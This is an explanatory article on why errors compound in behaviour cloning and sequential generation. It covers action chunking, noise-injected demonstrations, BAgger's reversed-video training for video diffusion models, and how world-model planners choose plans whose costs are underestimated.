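Control engineers call a system stable if the effects of a disturbance die out. A robot system is open-loop stable if they die out while the robot carries out a fixed list of actions without checking its state, and closed-loop stable if they die out while a policy reacts to the state at every step. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) describes stability as the continuous counterpart of recoverability.

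A policy's reaction to a deviation can change the multiplier. If a deviation would shrink to 90% of its size at each step, but the policy mistakenly adds back 20% of the deviation, the multiplier rises from 0.9 to 1.1. The policy has then made a stable system unstable, even if it acts perfectly whenever the deviation is zero.

### Two stable machines with identical recordings

Simchowitz and colleagues proved that errors can grow exponentially even when the system is stable both in open loop and under the expert's control. Their proof uses two machines that a learner cannot tell apart from the recordings. Each has a state with two coordinates, x and y, and an action with two parts, u and v. With one choice of constants, the machines are

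Machine A: next x = 1.5x + 0.75y + u, next y = −0.75x + v

Machine B: next x = −0.875x + 0.75y + u, next y = v

Without control, both machines return to zero. In the recordings x is always zero, so the expert chooses u = −0.75y and v = 0 on both machines, which takes the state straight to zero. The recordings from the two machines are therefore identical.

The learner can copy this rule, but the recordings never show how the expert reacts when x is not zero. Suppose the learner's policy adds a × x to u. The terms in y cancel, which leaves

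next x = (1.5 + a)x on machine A, and (−0.875 + a)x on machine B

A deviation shrinks only if a is between −2.5 and −0.5 on machine A, and between −0.125 and 1.875 on machine B, so no value works for both. The best compromise is about −0.31, which makes a deviation grow by 19% a step on either machine, so a deviation of 0.001 passes 1 after 41 steps. Doing nothing would be safe on both machines, but it would not imitate the expert. It is safe on machine A only because y pushes x back towards zero, and copying the expert's −0.75y cancels that push.

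The full construction adds a part of the task that the learner can fit only approximately, which produces the small initial error in x. Let e be the training error that a good learner can achieve with n demonstrations. Up to a constant, the error in use is then at least

the smaller of 1.05ᴴ × e and a fixed ceiling

The factor 1.05ᴴ is about 131 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200. If e falls in proportion to 1/n, every 100 additional steps require about 131 times as many demonstrations to keep this lower bound the same. The ceiling is lower for policies whose actions can change more abruptly from one state to the next.

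This result applies when the learner does not know the dynamics and has only the expert's recordings. It also assumes that the learner's policy depends only on the current state and varies smoothly with it, and that any randomness in the policy is the same in every state. The bound holds for any training method, including behavioural cloning and offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recordings and a known cost. A learner that knew the dynamics could consider only policies that keep the system stable, and its error in use would then be at most a constant multiple of its training error.

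A policy can escape this particular construction if any one of the three restrictions on it is relaxed. For example, a policy with memory could compare successive states to identify which machine it is controlling. Simchowitz and colleagues also tested diffusion policies, which produce an action by gradually removing noise from random numbers, and found that they did better than ordinary cloning on a simulated version of the hard problem. As training went on, the cloned policy controlled the system less well even though its validation loss fell. Random actions did better than every learned policy because the system was stable, so the effects of those actions died out.

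If the dynamics can be unstable in open loop, the worst-case error grows at least as fast as 2ᴴ, up to a ceiling, for any policy learned from the expert's recordings, even one with memory. The proof requires the number of state coordinates to grow with H, but only logarithmically. But if the expert's states are spread widely enough, plain cloning of a smooth, stabilising expert has an error at most proportional to H times the training error.

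These theorems prove that hard problems exist but don't show how common they are. Foster and colleagues found that error did not grow with episode length in Walker2d, which also has continuous actions. Still, a robotics developer cannot assume that cloning is safe just because the robot and the expert are both stable.

### Executing several actions at once

Many robot policies use action chunking, which means they predict a sequence of actions from one observation and carry out several of them before taking another observation. According to *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), a common argument for chunking is that making fewer decisions leaves fewer opportunities for errors to compound. Zhang and colleagues argue more specifically that chunking lets a stable system correct itself.

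In the earlier example, the deviation would have shrunk to 90% of its size at each step, but the policy's mistake added 20% back. Suppose the policy instead plans eight actions at once and predicts that the deviation will halve at every step. For a deviation x, the mistakes in its planned actions add 0.2x, 0.1x, 0.05x and so on. The true deviation rises to 1.1x after one step, but falls to 0.95x after four and 0.64x after eight. After nine of these eight-action chunks, or 72 steps, an initial deviation of 0.001 has shrunk to about 0.00002. If the robot carries out only the first action of each plan before planning again, the deviation grows by 10% a step, as before.

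Zhang and colleagues proved that if a system is open-loop stable and the chunks are long enough, the error during deployment stays within a constant multiple of the training error, whatever the horizon. The chunks can be short because the required length grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe the system. The proof assumes that each plan would keep some imagined system stable, as in the example, but that system need not resemble the real one.

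They tested this on a simulated task in which a robot arm hangs up a tool. The policies predicted between 4 and 32 actions at a time, and they varied how many of these the arm carried out before the next prediction. Carrying out a few actions instead of one greatly raised the success rate, but very long chunks lowered it again. The number of actions predicted mattered less. Because the expert always acted the same way in a given state and the learner could see the full state, the benefit can't have come from handling several strategies or making up for hidden information, two other common explanations for chunking.

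In this task the policy chose target positions for the arm's hand, and a fast low-level controller moved the arm towards them. This controller makes the system stable in open loop. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (2026) analyses how the strength of the controller's corrections changes the growth of a policy's errors.

*Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (October 2026) suggests that the necessary stability is often missing. It reports how an action error develops from individual states, both when the robot finishes its chunk and when it replans. Few states were clearly stable, and where the researchers could determine the growth rate, errors commonly grew. They conclude that developers who want a policy to recover from errors should explicitly train it to do so.

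### Adding noise to the demonstrations

In an unstable system, a deviation grows while the robot carries out a chunk of actions without using new observations. Zhang and colleagues found that simple chunking was "disastrous" on HalfCheetah, a simulated running task without a stabilising low-level controller. In the worst case, ordinary recordings of demonstrations are not enough for any learner, so the researchers changed how the recordings are made.

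The expert chooses an action, and the program adds a random disturbance before the robot carries it out. The recording pairs each state the robot reaches with the action the expert intended there, without the disturbance. Suppose each step multiplies a deviation x by 1.1 and the expert corrects it with an action of −0.6x. A recording that stays at x = 0 shows only that the expert does nothing there. If noise pushes the robot to x = 0.1, the expert responds with −0.06, which gives the learner an example of how to recover.

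The noise disturbs the robot's actions, as the learner's own mistakes will. The dynamics amplify both in the same directions, so the recorded displacements are largest in the directions where mistakes would grow fastest. Adding noise serves the same purpose as ALVINN's shifted images without requiring the developer to calculate what the expert would have done. Unlike DAgger, it also keeps the expert in control throughout, and the developer collects the data only once.

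Zhang and colleagues recommend leaving some demonstrations free of noise. A constantly disturbed robot may rarely be exactly on the intended path, so a policy trained only on its recordings could be wrong there. They proved that when half the demonstrations have noise and half don't, the policy's error in use is at most proportional to H times its training error. The proof requires smooth dynamics and policies, an expert that keeps the system stable, and noise that is not too large.

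The method was tested on HalfCheetah and on Humanoid, in which a simulated person must walk without falling. Each run had 300 steps, and half of the demonstrations were free of noise. The comparison included DAgger and DART, an older method that adjusts the noise to the learner's errors. Both collected data in five rounds.

| Task | Effect of adding noise | DAgger and DART |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Large improvement over plain cloning if the noise was strong enough | About as good as simple noise |
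| Humanoid | Reliable improvement | Sometimes worse than simple noise |

On Humanoid, Zhang and colleagues attribute DAgger's difficulties to its poor early policies, and DART's to excessive noise. On HalfCheetah, even the strongest noise, which changed each motor command by about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1, improved performance. Recording the disturbed actions instead of the intended ones ruined performance. The share of noise-free demonstrations made little difference once there were enough noisy ones.

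These results show that a learner can get examples of recovery without acting itself. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether DAgger's repeated rounds add anything further. Both tasks are simulated, and deliberately disturbing a real robot during delicate work may be impractical.

### How generated video decays

Video models also have continuous outputs. Many are diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image over a series of steps. Some generate a video in order, a few frames at a time, and these are subject to exposure bias, as text generators are. In *BAgger*, Po, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe the usual symptoms: colours become too strong, details blur and movement fades.

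DAgger would need an expert to continue each damaged video correctly, but nobody can easily draw the frames that would gradually restore it. Po and colleagues get such examples by playing the model's own videos backwards:

1. The model receives the opening of a real video and generates the rest of a five-second clip, which tends to get worse as it goes on.
2. A program reverses the clip, so that it runs from the worst frames back to the real ones, and changes the text description to say that the video is in reverse.
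3. As in DAgger, the new examples join the original training data, a new version of the model trains on the whole collection, and the process repeats.

Each clip has seven blocks of frames. In a reversed clip, the first four serve only as context, so the model does not learn to produce the damaged frames. It learns to predict the last three. The first two of these come from early in the model's own output, and the third is real.

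Po and colleagues started with 55,000 real clips and added 27,000 reversed ones in each round. They then generated 50-second videos and scored them automatically. To measure decay, they took the average score of each video's first fifth and subtracted the average score of the whole video.

| Training | Average image quality | Decay in image quality | Decay in aesthetic score | Amount of motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
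| Real clips only | 60.0 | 7.3 | 5.1 | 81.3 |
| BAgger, one round | 53.7 | 11.8 | 4.8 | 61.7 |
| BAgger, two rounds | 60.0 | 5.9 | 3.8 | 80.5 |
| BAgger, three rounds | 63.4 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 76.6 |

After three rounds, the decay in image quality had halved and the decay in aesthetic score had fallen by about a third. Average image quality also rose, so the decay did not shrink merely because the videos started out poor. One round made the results worse because the model overcorrected and produced washed-out colours, and later rounds included examples of this fault. The comparison used the same original clips and the same number of training updates, so it is good evidence that the corrective clips helped. Some decay remained, and the videos had slightly less motion than the original model's.

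Training on real clips had already included random noise in the model's context frames. Adding a little noise during generation as well worsened the decay in image quality to 12.3. Noise helps a robot learner because the dynamics turn it into the kinds of displacement that the learner's own mistakes would cause, but random noise in a video frame does not look like the excessive colour or lost detail that a video model's mistakes produce.

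Po and colleagues also compared their model with Self Forcing, which generates videos during training and learns to match the output of a teacher model about ten times its size. Self Forcing scored higher on frame quality (64.8 against 59.4) but lower on motion (73.9 against 87.6), and its later frames were nearly still. Reversal is also limited by its assumption that a video played backwards is still plausible, which is more convincing for someone walking than for a glass breaking.

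The same problem can occur within a single image, because each step of noise removal starts from the result of the last. *SOAR* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained an image model to correct its own intermediate errors. The model scored 0.78 on a test of whether images match their descriptions, compared with 0.70 after ordinary fine-tuning.

### World models and the plans they favour

A robot can also choose its actions using a world model, which predicts what would happen after a series of actions. A planning program compares many such series and carries out the one with the best predicted result. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the main problem is that the planner considers actions leading to unfamiliar states, and that reducing drift on familiar states does not solve it.

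Suppose a model predicts a cost of 2 for a familiar plan and 1 for an unusual one, but the true costs are 2.1 and 10. The planner chooses the unusual plan because the model is wrong about it. You et al. call such an underestimate a hole. An overestimate is usually less harmful because the planner avoids that plan.

If a planner chooses the plan with the lowest predicted cost, that plan's true cost exceeds the best plan's by at most 2g, where g is the largest gap between predicted and true cost for any plan considered. The chosen plan's true cost is at most g above its predicted cost. Its predicted cost is no higher than the best plan's, which is at most g above the best plan's true cost. The average prediction error on recorded data does not limit g, because it does not constrain predictions for unrecorded states.

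Rollout training can reduce drift in a world model. The model predicts several steps ahead from its own earlier predictions and learns from the recorded outcome. You et al. argue that this improves predictions near the recorded data but doesn't eliminate errors in unfamiliar states. To handle those errors, a developer would need data from those states or a planner that penalises plans for going too far from the recorded data.

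You et al. compared validation loss with success on a navigation task and on PushT, in which the controller pushes an object into position. Across all their runs, the rank correlation between the two was only 0.024. A measure of prediction accuracy on the states the planner could reach had a correlation of 0.62 with success. On PushT, three models trained to predict one step ahead had validation losses within about 8% of one another, but their success rates ranged from 78% to 92%.

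The experiment supports the claim that validation loss predicts success poorly, but not the claim that rollout training leaves success unchanged. On PushT, models succeeded 91.3% of the time with rollout training and 84.7% with one-step training. On the navigation task, the figures were 88.7% and 88.0%. Each average comes from only three training runs, and one weak run accounts for part of the difference on PushT. You et al. acknowledge that more runs are needed. Their diagnosis has not yet produced a better way to select models, since choosing them by accuracy on reachable states did no better than choosing them by measured success.
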